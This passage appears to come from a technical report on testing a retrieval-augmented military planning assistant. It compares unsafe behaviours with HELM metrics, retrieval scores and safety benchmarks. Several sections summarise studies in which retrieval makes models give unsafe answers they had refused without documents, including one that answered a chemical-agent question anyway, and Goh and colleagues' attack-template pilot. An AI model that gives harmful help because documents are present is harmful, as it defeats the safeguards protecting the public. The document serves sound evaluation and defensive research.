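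*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), one of HELM's successors, combines five existing tests covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. In one test the model answers multiple-choice questions about social groups. In the other four it responds to prompts, many of them requests for help with something harmful, and two other language models rate the responses.

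Scores on most of these tests are now close to the maximum. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives results for six leading models from the October 2025 release. All six scored at least 0.92 out of 1 on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 plainly harmful requests. They differed far more on HarmBench, where scores ranged from 0.40 for Grok-4 to 0.98 for GPT-5. A test is saturated when most models score so high that it hardly separates them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests*, *Anthropic Red Team* and *XSTest* mark three of the five tests as saturated.

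Little of HELM Safety is relevant to the planning system, because none of the 17 behaviours involves a planner making a harmful request, such as asking how to build a bomb. The exception is XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Planners ask which bridges the engineers will destroy and what the artillery will fire at, and an LLM that refused to answer would exhibit UCA 10 (no response). XSTest has no such questions, so a developer would have to write some.

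Another successor, AIR-Bench, groups its tests under headings taken from company policies and regulations. Under one heading, system and operational risks, the models in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) scored between 0.28 and 0.98. These scores describe models on their own and cannot show who has access to the planning software, even though the heading sounds close to Schulker's list. Kaiyom and colleagues state that HELM Safety cannot designate a model as safe because it does not cover every risk.

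### The 17 behaviours and the seven classes

The table below compares Schulker's 17 behaviours with HELM's seven classes. The columns and marks are a reconstruction, not Schulker's. They assume that a developer applies HELM's formulas to questions about planning orders, using each formula on whichever part of the software it suits. For example, the retriever would get a ranking score, and the LLM would get an accuracy score on questions for which it had received the right passages.

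"D" means that the metric measures the behaviour directly, and "I" means indirectly. An indirect metric captures only part of the behaviour or also changes for other reasons. Robustness and fairness largely measure accuracy under altered conditions, so they have a mark only where accuracy has a D.

| UCA | Behaviour | Acc. | Cal. | Rob. | Fair. | Bias | Tox. | Eff. | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
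| 1 | Embedding model gives an incorrect vector | I | – | – | – | – | – | – | Ranking scores fall, but other faults lower them too |
| 2 | Embedding model gives the vector too late | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | The time formula covers writing text, not embedding |
| 3 | Embedding model gives no vector | I | – | – | – | – | – | – | A search that fails scores 0, whatever the cause |
| 4 | Retriever does not return relevant records | D | – | D | I | – | – | – | NDCG falls when a passage is missing; altered questions show when this happens, and group scores show to whom |
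| 5 | Retriever returns irrelevant records | I | – | – | – | – | – | – | Scores fall only if these records rank above relevant ones |
| 6 | Retriever returns records too late | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | The time formula does not cover search |
| 7 | Retriever returns no records | I | – | – | – | – | – | – | Scores 0, the same as only irrelevant records |
| 8 | LLM gives a non-factual response | D | I | D | I | – | – | – | Wrong answers lower accuracy, also on misspelt questions; confidence shows which answers to doubt, and group scores show who gets the wrong ones |
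| 9 | LLM responds too late | – | – | – | – | – | – | I | The time formula leaves out the queue |
| 10 | LLM does not respond | I | – | – | – | – | – | – | A blank scores 0, the same as a wrong answer |
| 11 | LLM gives information it should not share | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | No class takes account of who may see an answer |
| 12 | Interface does not pass on the input | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | HELM's tests bypass the interface |
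| 13 | System gives access to unauthorised people | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | No class tests who can get in |
| 14 | System responds too late | – | – | – | – | – | – | I | Writing the answer is only part of the wait |
| 15 | System does not pass on the output | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | HELM's tests bypass the interface |
| 16 | Human does not oversee the outputs | – | I | – | – | – | – | – | Confidence can show which answers need checking, not whether anyone checks them |
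| 17 | System does not give easily usable responses | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | No class measures how easily people can use an answer |

Only 15 of the 119 cells have a mark, and four of those marks indicate direct measures. Two behaviours have a direct measure, eight have only indirect measures, and seven have no measure at all.

The formula for "Efficiency" covers part of two of the four behaviours in which something is late, though the name suggests that it covers all four. Somebody who relied on class names would therefore fill in more cells. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of AI safety benchmarks, credits HELM with treating the choice of scenarios and metrics as a design problem. It also argues that anyone comparing benchmarks must record what each metric means and how testers compute it. A developer needs the same information to fill in such a table.

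### Empty columns

The first of Schulker's two conclusions from his table was that some classes of metrics are irrelevant to the losses. This also holds for the reconstruction. Its bias and toxicity columns have no marks, so neither metric measures any of the unsafe behaviours.

Liang and colleagues did not expect all of HELM's results to matter for every use, and they advised practitioners to first pick out the scenarios and metrics that fit their own conditions. They still measured accuracy and other properties together because researchers often report accuracy and leave the rest to separate tests, if they test them at all, so nobody sees when an improvement in one property makes another worse.

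This is a fair argument for computing a toxicity score on the planning system anyway, especially as the detector can run on answers the developer has already collected. But the score shouldn't decide whether the staff may use the system. It probably wouldn't help to choose between models either, since HELM found that toxicity in its core scenarios was low on average and similar across models.

### Empty rows

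Schulker also concluded that the LLM literature of the time did not help to measure cyber and information security risks. For example, the rows for UCA 11 and UCA 13, in which protected information reaches the wrong people, are both empty. HELM separately tests whether a model reproduces copyrighted text from its training data, but that is quite different from testing whether it reveals an order the staff wants to keep secret. Liang and colleagues called for broader tests of privacy, and researchers have built more security metrics since 2024.

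The seven empty rows need different remedies. For late vectors and late records, the developer can time the components. For inputs and outputs that the interface doesn't pass on, the developer can use an error log, as in any other software. Leaks and unauthorised access require security tests, and only people who use the system can show whether its responses are easy to use. An empty row means only that HELM has no metric for the behaviour, so it isn't evidence that the behaviour is under control. Often a metric exists elsewhere.

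*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) found similar gaps on a larger scale. It sorted the questions of several benchmarks by the risks that matter under the EU's AI Act. Of 13 capabilities, three had no questions and another seven had only a token number. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities had 17 questions in total, which could still earn a "yes" in a yes/no table. A developer should therefore write the number of test items next to each mark, since three questions about amendments would provide very little evidence about UCA 4.

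### Indirect marks

Eight behaviours have only indirect marks, and these are the easiest to misread. If the planning system answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, the other five could be wrong answers, which may lead to faulty decisions, or blanks, which delay the planners by a few minutes each. Accuracy is 95% either way. If it fell to 80%, the developer would have good reason to look for blanks. But a score of 95% doesn't show that blanks are rare enough, because the limit for blanks might be one in 100.

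An indirect metric can therefore suggest that an unsafe behaviour is present, but the developer needs a direct measure to rule it out. For UCA 10, the direct measure is the number of questions with no response divided by the total number of questions.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) similarly separates primary from secondary coverage when it compares 40 benchmarks with a list of risks. Seven benchmarks give secondary coverage of robustness, but none of the 40 has the main purpose of testing how an error spreads through a multi-step plan or whether an agent behaves the same way when someone rewords the task. Counting only those seven would therefore make robustness seem well covered.

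### When toxicity, bias and fairness matter

Toxicity is not in the planning table because of the losses chosen at the start of the analysis. The losses would be different for a city health department's chatbot that anyone can ask about vaccines, pregnancy or sexually transmitted infections. One would be a person being harmed by wrong advice. Another would be a person staying away from a clinic because the chatbot's replies were insulting. An insulting reply would then be an unsafe behaviour, which the toxicity score measures directly.

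Bias is also relevant if the chatbot's replies repeatedly associate HIV with one ethnic group, since people from that group may stop asking questions. To measure this, HELM's bias metric would have to count how often ethnic groups and diseases appear together, instead of genders and occupations. Fairness is relevant because someone who writes in African American English should get advice as accurate as anyone else's.

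The developer couldn't take these numbers from HELM, because HELM lists biomedical and clinical text among the areas it doesn't cover. The developer would also need to check the detector. If it marks a sentence about an immigrant grocer as toxic, it may well also mark frank medical language as toxic, so somebody would have to read the replies it flags.

Toxicity can also be relevant in a defence setting. In *TE of AI Enabled System Case Study*, Charnetzki (2025) lists hazards for RAG systems, including that the system generates unacceptable content in response to a harmless prompt. An organisation that counts abusive text as unacceptable content therefore needs a toxicity metric, even if all its users are officers.

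One objection to this dependence on the list of losses is that a short list can hide a harm, and the omission then looks like a finding in the table. Suppose the planning system receives 400 questions, 100 of them from allied officers who write English as a second language. One version gets 5% wrong in each group, which makes 20 errors. Another gets 20 wrong for the allied officers and none for the rest. Both versions are 95% accurate and produce the same number of possible faulty decisions, so the planning staff's list gives no reason to prefer the first, even though the second answers one in five of the allied officers' questions wrongly.

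Adding the loss would fix this. The new loss might be that some officers get worse support than others because of how they write. The hazard would be that the system answers one group's questions less accurately than another's, and the fairness marks for UCA 4 and UCA 8 would change from indirect to direct. The developer would then have to collect questions from allied officers, because HELM does not cover the difference between native and non-native speakers, another gap that Liang and colleagues name.

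With enough losses, every class becomes relevant and the table no longer helps anyone choose. The order of the tests then has to follow the stakeholders' ranking of the losses. It also matters who the stakeholders are. If nobody asks the allied officers what they stand to lose, the staff may never think of unequal service, and the fairness score will seem minor.

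## Does a good model score mean a safe system?

HELM and BIG-bench test a language model by itself. In the planning system, the answer an officer sees also depends on the retriever, the prompt and the interface, so the system can be much worse than its model. Let *r* be the share of questions for which the retriever returns every passage needed, *a* the share of those questions that the LLM answers correctly, and *b* the share it answers correctly when a passage is missing. Then

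share of correct answers = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

Suppose the retriever finds everything needed for 85% of the questions that depend on an amendment, and the LLM answers 98% of these correctly (*a* = 0.98). The LLM's training data doesn't include a new order, so *b*, the LLM's accuracy on the remaining questions, is close to zero, and the system gets about 83% right overall. A perfect LLM would raise this only to 85%, while a retriever that found everything needed for 95% of the questions would raise it to 93% with the same LLM. A benchmark for language models can at most help the developer estimate *a*.

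### Four test levels

Charnetzki and Pomales divide the testing of RAG systems into four levels:

- **Model:** the LLM or the embedding model by itself. Testers use benchmarks and model cards, which are documents in which a model's developer describes it and reports its test results.
- **Component:** the retrieval component, or the generation component with its prompt.
- **Capability:** the whole software, from question to answer.
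- **System:** the software together with its users and guardrails, such as access controls and user training.

They then assign tests to six critical hazard scenarios meant to represent the most common worst cases. Several of the tests are red teaming, in which testers try to make the software misbehave.

| Scenario | System | Capability | Component | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user succeeds in generating malicious content | Red teaming of guardrails | Red teaming for malicious use | – | Benchmarks and model cards for malicious content and robustness |
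| User engages in unauthorised use | Red teaming of guardrails | Red teaming for unauthorised use | – | – |
| Software generates unacceptable content from a harmless prompt | – | Red teaming for the specific content | – | Benchmarks and model cards for malicious content |
| Output of unacceptable quality goes undetected | User tests of the guardrails for detecting it | Answer correctness, answer relevance | Context precision, context recall, context relevance, faithfulness | Benchmarks and model cards for task performance and hallucinations |
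| User can't correct output of unacceptable quality | User tests of corrections, fallbacks and fail-safes | – | – | – |
| User relies on the system too much or too little | User tests of reliance and trust | – | – | – |

Three scenarios have no model-level test: unauthorised use, output that the user can't correct, and misplaced reliance. The last two have only system-level tests, so testing without users would not cover them.

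Unauthorised use here is different from access by unauthorised people (UCA 13). Charnetzki and Pomales ask whether a human must do some of the work that the software could support. An officer authorised to read the order might ask the system to choose which bridge to destroy. Whether that is allowed depends on the staff's rules, which a benchmark for language models doesn't contain.

Only the fourth scenario, which includes the wrong answer about the bridge, has tests at all four levels. The component tests measure whether the retriever found the right passages (the three "context" metrics) and whether the LLM kept to them (faithfulness). Charnetzki and Pomales rated the six scenarios for a fictional business-intelligence application, and only this one was high for both technical risk and impact on the mission. They rated uncorrectable output low for technical risk but high for impact. A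 planning staff would have to make its own ratings. The scheme is a plan for testing, and Charnetzki and Pomales don't report results from using it.

### When retrieval makes a model less safe

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested whether a model that refuses harmful requests still refuses them when it retrieves from a document store that contains nothing harmful. They used 5,592 harmful questions and 11 models. Each model first answered without documents. It was then given the five English Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched the question and told to answer using only those. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each answer was unsafe.

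Eight of the 11 models gave unsafe answers much more often with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of risk categories in which it gave them rose from seven to all 16.

Harmful passages explain only a small part of the increase. For 94.7% of the questions, none of the five passages contained a harmful answer. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for five of the models.

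| Model | No retrieval | All five passages safe | At least one passage unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe passages were dangerous but rare, so 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came from prompts with only safe passages.

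An and colleagues read a sample of these answers. In some, the model put harmless information to a harmful use, for example by turning a passage about police tracking cars with GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In others, it added information from its own training that it had withheld when it had no documents. Even one passage could change a model's behaviour, and more passages increased the effect. The researchers suspect that safety training doesn't carry over because a RAG prompt gives the model a different task, summarising sources, but they leave the mechanism to future research.

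The second pattern also affects harmless questions like the ones planners ask. An and colleagues gave the models 445 harmless questions with five random passages and told them to answer only from the passages. A model that followed this instruction would have got almost nothing right. Phi-3-Medium answered 28.8% correctly and Llama-2-70B 21.1%, so both were drawing on their training, while Llama-3-8B answered only 0.3%. Answering from training produces some right answers to questions about Wikipedia facts, but it would probably produce an invented opening time for the bridge.

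The study used a retriever that matched words instead of comparing vectors, included no models trained specially for retrieval, and tested mostly small models from 2023 and 2024. Its percentages therefore don't describe current systems, but they show that a refusal rate measured on questions alone can be wrong by a factor of 30 once the prompt also contains documents.

### Unwilling or unable to answer

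Gemma-7B appears to be an exception in the table, since safe passages slightly reduced its unsafe answers. But it also refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the passages, often responding that the passages contained nothing relevant. It seemed safe because it was bad at finding information in the passages. A poor retriever can also make a system seem safe by failing to find the dangerous document.

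Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, designed a benchmark to separate these explanations. It bypasses the retriever and gives the model its documents directly, in four conditions:

- **Model only:** no documents.
- **Oracle:** one of the documents contains the answer to the harmful question.
- **On-topic:** the documents concern the same subject but don't include the one with the answer.
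- **Random:** the documents concern unrelated, harmless subjects, such as gardens.

A refusal is better evidence of a working safeguard in the oracle condition, where the model has the information it needs to answer, than in the random condition, where it may refuse only because it couldn't find anything. A model that refuses for lack of information may answer when somebody adds the missing document.

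The researchers tested five open models on 346 questions. The table gives the share of harmful questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Model only | Oracle | On-topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
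| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

A correct answer isn't always harmful, so three other models separately judged harmfulness. An answer counted as unsafe if at least two of them marked it unsafe. By this measure too, all five models were least safe in the oracle condition and safest in the random one, so long prompts alone don't explain the loss of safety.

The on-topic results only partly support An and colleagues. For Gemma, Llama and Ministral, harmful answers fell to about the same level as without documents, or lower. They rose slightly for Phi and clearly only for Qwen. When asked about dispersing a chemical agent, Qwen wrote that the documents didn't contain the information, then answered anyway. The two studies used different models, documents and judges. Some passages that An and colleagues counted as safe may also have contained useful hints that their automatic judges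 missed.

The judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* disagreed fairly often. One marked 14% of all answers as unsafe and another marked 20%, and agreement between judges ranged from moderate to substantial. *RAG-Safety-Bench* also reports only one run, on small models and in English. Its results are therefore better evidence of differences between conditions than of any model's exact rate of harmful answers.

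A planning staff can use the same four conditions with harmless questions. The tester would ask about the bridge four times, giving the LLM page 63 and the amendment the first time, then passages about other bridges, then passages about rations, and finally no passages. The LLM should give an opening time only in the first condition. If it answers "six hours" in any of the others, it is guessing, even though the answer is correct.

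### Construct validity

Gemma's low rate of unsafe answers does not measure what its name suggests. This is a problem of construct validity, the extent to which a score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. HELM's F1 score has the same problem when it rates a wrong opening time above the right one.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They gave small models further training on multiple-choice and yes/no questions, and some of the models then replied to safety questions with a single character. Such replies are useless and can't help anyone do harm, but the automatic judge Llama Guard 3 marked many of them as unsafe, so the scores understated how safe these models were.

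*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how common such problems are. Its 29 expert reviewers assessed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

- 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is one example.
- 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity.
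- 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

Two reviewers independently examined the same articles and agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate. But even if the true share of articles reporting statistical tests were twice as high, most benchmark articles would still give readers no way to tell whether a difference between models is real or due to chance.

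Bean and colleagues also divide construct validity into kinds, some of which give a developer specific questions to ask. Content validity depends on whether the test covers every important part of the subject, so a test on planning orders that includes no amendments lacks it. Ecological validity depends on how closely the test resembles real use. A benchmark of short, clean questions is more like an exam than a staff officer's hurried search through a long order.

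The choice of test questions can also distort a score. Bean and colleagues mention maths exams taken without a calculator, which use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on such an exam doesn't predict how well it will handle larger numbers. Test questions about a planning order can distort a score in a similar way if the person writing them skims the order and asks about whatever is easiest to find.

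A test has convergent validity if its scores correlate with those of other tests of the same property, and discriminant validity if they don't also correlate with scores for different properties. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both ideas to 56 AI benchmarks.

### Do general benchmarks predict harm?

Many safety benchmarks had poor discriminant validity in 2024, according to Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*. They wanted to know whether safety scores measured anything beyond a model's general ability. For chat models, they collected the scores of 26 models on capability benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard. They rescaled each benchmark to the same mean and spread, and gave each model a capabilities score:

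capabilities score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

Here *z* is the model's rescaled score on a benchmark and *w* is that benchmark's weight. The researchers chose the weights using principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, so that the combined score captured as much of the variation between models as possible, about 71%. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

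MT-Bench, which measures how well a model's conversational replies match human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7% with capability. The correlation was 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A company could therefore present a larger model as safer when it was only more capable.

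The models date from the time of Llama 2 and Llama 3, so the figures are out of date, but a developer can repeat the method with current models. For the planning system, a "safety" score that correlates with capability isn't necessarily flawed, because a more capable LLM may well misread fewer passages. But it would be a mistake to count that score and a capability score as separate pieces of evidence.

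Medicine allows a more direct test because doctors can judge how much harm a piece of advice would do. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 cases based on real questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists. It listed 4,249 possible actions for these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and physicians rated the harm that could result from taking or omitting each one. Of the 31 LLMs tested, the worst made at least one severely harmful error in 22.2% of cases, and the best in about 9%.

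Omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test, made up 76.6% of the severe errors. An answer about the bridge that leaves out the amendment is also an error of omission. A control program that always recommended reassurance rather than action made a severe error in more than a quarter of the cases, a higher rate than any of the LLMs.

The team compared three measures from its own test with five existing benchmarks. Only three of the 15 pairs had a statistically significant correlation. The measure of overall safety had a correlation of 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in safety between models that each benchmark accounts for on its own, which is only about 40%.

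MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, had no significant correlation with safety, although its subject is the closest. This doesn't prove that medical knowledge is irrelevant to safety, because the usual tests of it are saturated. But a hospital couldn't rely on MedQA scores to choose the safer model.

A 2026 version of the study also found that several clinical RAG systems did better than general-purpose models. Retrieval can thus make a system safer than a bare model, although An and colleagues found that it made systems less safe when requests were harmful. Wu and colleagues caution that their rates measure performance on a list of rated actions, not patient outcomes. Their automatic grader often counted an action as omitted when the model had only implied it.

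### What model scores are good for

Model-level tests are still useful. They take little effort, since many scores are already public and a developer can run more benchmarks before building anything. They also let a developer ask every candidate the same questions, which is hard to arrange once each model has its own prompt and retriever.

Suppose a developer has ten candidate models, and testing one in the full planning system takes two days of staff time. Testing all ten would take 20 days. If model-level tests rule out seven, testing the other three in the full system would take six days.

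Rejecting a model this way is reasonable if the other parts of the system can't make up for its fault. In the formula at the start of this section, the share of correct answers can't exceed *a* if the LLM does no better with missing passages than with complete ones. An LLM that misreads 30% of the passages in a test like the real task will therefore get at least 30% of the answers wrong, however good the retriever is.

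Missing knowledge, by contrast, is a fault that retrieval can fix. On the harmless questions in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's study, the five models answered only 4% to 10% correctly without documents, but 82% to 92% with documents that contained the answer, so rejecting them for lack of knowledge would have been a mistake. Their accuracy fell to between 20% and 33% when the documents included distracting material and less of the relevant text, which is a reason to test candidates with imperfect passages too.

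Model scores are less reliable for choosing the safest model. An and colleagues found that models' safety ranking stayed mostly the same with retrieval, and concluded that the safest model without retrieval will probably be the safest with it. In the later study, Phi-4 was the safest in both settings, but Qwen fell from third of five without documents to last in the oracle and on-topic conditions.

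Small score differences between top models are especially weak evidence that one will make a safer system. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. The survey argues that the choice of prompt or leaked test questions can affect scores as much as the remaining differences between models. A developer with one candidate model scoring 94% and another scoring 95% should usually keep both and test them in the system.

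### Testing the application in Singapore

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, has turned this advice into a procedure. Its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is voluntary guidance that draws on a pilot with more than 30 companies. It is for testing the finished application just before release and names five risks: hallucination and inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content, data leakage, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts.

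The developer first decides which of these risks apply, how much to test and what score is good enough. The developer then tests the outputs, examining only the application's answers, and afterwards tests its internal components, particularly when the outputs fall short. These two kinds of test correspond to the capability and component levels in Charnetzki and Pomales's scheme.

IMDA rejects a single pass mark for all applications, because a medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service. It accepts public benchmarks if they are well designed and represent the application's context. It recommends no ready-made benchmark for data leakage, because the danger depends on which sensitive data the application can access. Planning orders are an uncommon context, so the staff would have to write most of their own test questions.

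GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, has tried black-box testing on two public chatbots. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, describe the pilot, which used 1,600 basic prompts and another 33,600 made by applying attack templates to them. The safety score was the share of prompts that received a safe response:

safety score = (safe responses) / (prompts)

What counted as safe depended on the application. An empathetic reply to a message about self-harm might pass a general safety classifier, but an organisation may not want its refund chatbot to discuss the subject at all. The team therefore advises checking the automatic judge against human ratings. The team reports that the tests revealed risks before release and gave developers time to deal with them, but it doesn't publish the two chatbots' scores.

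Goh and colleagues warn that a perfect score doesn't mean zero risk, because the test covers only some of the possible attacks and the judge makes mistakes. A system with a poor score may still be fit for release if something outside the software, such as a login, makes attacks less likely. They also recommend measuring usefulness separately, since a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect safety score.

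IMDA's five risks cover wrong answers and leaked information in the planning system, but leave out most of the ten behaviours in which an answer is late, missing or unusable. IMDA also expects developers to run ordinary software tests, which should catch many of these. Neither kind of testing would catch missing oversight (UCA 16), because a black-box test ends when the answer appears, before an officer has decided whether to check it.

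## Which metrics show that retrieval has failed?

The developer has to look at what the retriever returned to find out why a planner read "four hours" instead of "six hours". Four behaviours on Schulker's list can make retrieval fail: the embedding model gives an incorrect vector (UCA 1), or the retriever misses relevant records (UCA 4), returns irrelevant ones (UCA 5) or returns none (UCA 7).

### Recall, precision and context recall

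The usual metrics come from research on search engines. Gan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, define recall and precision for the top *k* passages, where *k* is how many the tester counts:

recall at *k* = (relevant passages in the top *k*) / (relevant passages in the store)

precision at *k* = (relevant passages in the top *k*) / (passages in the top *k*)

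Context recall counts information instead of passages. The tester lists the facts that the correct answer depends on and checks how many of them the retrieved passages contain:

context recall = (needed facts in the retrieved passages) / (needed facts)

Suppose three passages in the store are relevant to the question about the bridge. Paragraph 3b on page 63 gives the opening time as four hours, a timetable on page 88 repeats it, and the amendment changes it to six. The correct answer depends on two facts: paragraph 3b sets the opening time, and the amendment replaces four with six. Retriever A returns the five passages most similar to the question. Retriever B drops passages that repeat information it has already found and adds any amendment that changes a passage it has found.

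| Position | Retriever A | Retriever B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Page 63 | Page 63 |
| 2 | Timetable on page 88 | Another bridge |
| 3 | Another bridge | Engineers' equipment |
| 4 | Engineers' equipment | River depths |
| 5 | River depths | Amendment |

Only retriever B gives the LLM what it needs to answer "six hours". The next table shows both retrievers' scores on several metrics. The average similarity scores use assumed similarities to the question of 0.30 for the amendment and 0.82, 0.78, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.69 for the other passages, in A's order.

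| Metric | Retriever A | Retriever B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at 5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Precision at 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Context recall | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| NDCG | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Average similarity to the question | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Context recall and the miss rate on amended paragraphs both distinguish the two retrievers here, but recall can't because it gives the timetable the same weight as the amendment.

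Retriever A misses the amendment but scores higher on both NDCG and average similarity. Its NDCG is higher because it puts a duplicate in second place. Average similarity is an even worse safety metric, because A picks its passages by their similarity to the question, so no other set of five could score higher. Gan and colleagues also list the average similarity of the retrieved passages to one another, which measures how varied they are, but a varied set can also lack the amendment.

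### Missing passages and extra passages

A missed amendment is usually worse for the planner than an extra passage, because even a perfect LLM can't get "six hours" from the passages if the amendment isn't among them. If retrieval adds a passage about river depths, the right answer is still in the prompt and the LLM can ignore the rest. Recall over the passages needed for the answer should therefore count for more than precision or the order of the passages.

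Extra passages can still make answers worse, depending on what they contain. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on MultihopRAG, a set of questions that each require several documents. The model scored 84.0 without distracting material, 81.0 with random documents added, and 33.0 with hard negatives, which are passages that resemble the relevant ones but don't help. On another set, SealQA, hard negatives lowered its score only from 65.6 to 64.0.

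The passage about river depths and the one about another bridge lower precision equally, although only the second contains an opening time that the LLM might give by mistake. For UCA 5, a developer could therefore count the questions for which the retriever returned a passage with a competing answer.

Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RARE*, tested RAG systems on 48,322 questions about financial, economic and policy documents. They changed the wording of the questions and altered the documents, for example by deleting the sentence with the answer. The systems coped worst with altered documents, whatever the size of the LLM. They also did worse on questions that required several facts than on those that required one.

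The bridge question is the harder kind because it requires both page 63 and the amendment. Zeng and colleagues removed such questions if a single passage could answer them. Anyone testing the planning system should do the same, because if the amendment restates the whole paragraph, the question doesn't test whether the retriever can find two passages.

### Bad vectors and empty results

UCA 1 is hard to measure because there is no correct vector to compare with. Testers can only judge a question's vector by whether it is closer to the passages that answer the question than to other passages. They can check this by calculating recall for several values of *k*. If recall is low at 5 but high at 20, the needed passages rank just below the cut-off, and the developer can return more passages. If recall is still low at 200, returning a few more won't help.

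*Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) gives an example of the second case. A security engineer asks whether a vulnerability in lodash, a software library, is still unpatched. The document most similar to the question is the original warning, which states that no fix exists. The release note announcing the fix ranks 420th in a store of 2,300 documents because it mentions a release and a version number instead of the vulnerability.

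The embedding model may have represented both texts accurately in this example, so a low rank doesn't prove UCA 1. To isolate the embedding model's effect, the tester can replace only that model. Zeng and colleagues similarly retrieve passages with several embedding models and check whether the answer stays right. If every model misses the amendment, the cause is more likely the amendment's wording or the way the software split the documents.

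UCA 7 is easier to count. A retriever that always returns its top five gives an empty result only when something breaks, but many retrievers also discard passages below a minimum similarity. The direct metric is

empty-result rate = (answerable questions with no passage returned) / (answerable questions)

Average precision across questions can miss cases where retrieval returns nothing. Precision is then zero divided by zero, and some software leaves those questions out of the average. If 10 of 100 questions return nothing and the other 90 each have a precision of 0.40, the average is still 0.40. Questions that the order doesn't answer belong in a separate test, because an empty result is correct for them.

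### Sufficient context

A passage can be relevant without being enough to answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define context as sufficient if a plausible answer follows from the information in it. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, illustrate this with a question asking which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining what the error means is highly relevant but insufficient, while one that names CERN as the laboratory is sufficient.

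This definition can be applied without knowing the right answer, so an LLM can check the passages while the system is in use. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

Joren and colleagues then compared how models responded with sufficient and insufficient context. The table shows the results on a set of difficult questions that people had labelled.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
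|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

When the context was insufficient, every model declined to answer at least half of the questions but answered 15% to 40% incorrectly. These models date from 2024. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which includes newer models, found that most declined appropriately when part of the evidence was missing. They often invented an answer when the question was ambiguous and seemed answerable from general knowledge. A planner's question about how long it takes to build a floating bridge could be of this kind.

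Passages also made models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly without context and 66.1% with insufficient context. An empty result (UCA 7) may therefore be safer than five irrelevant passages (UCA 5), even though recall is zero in both cases.

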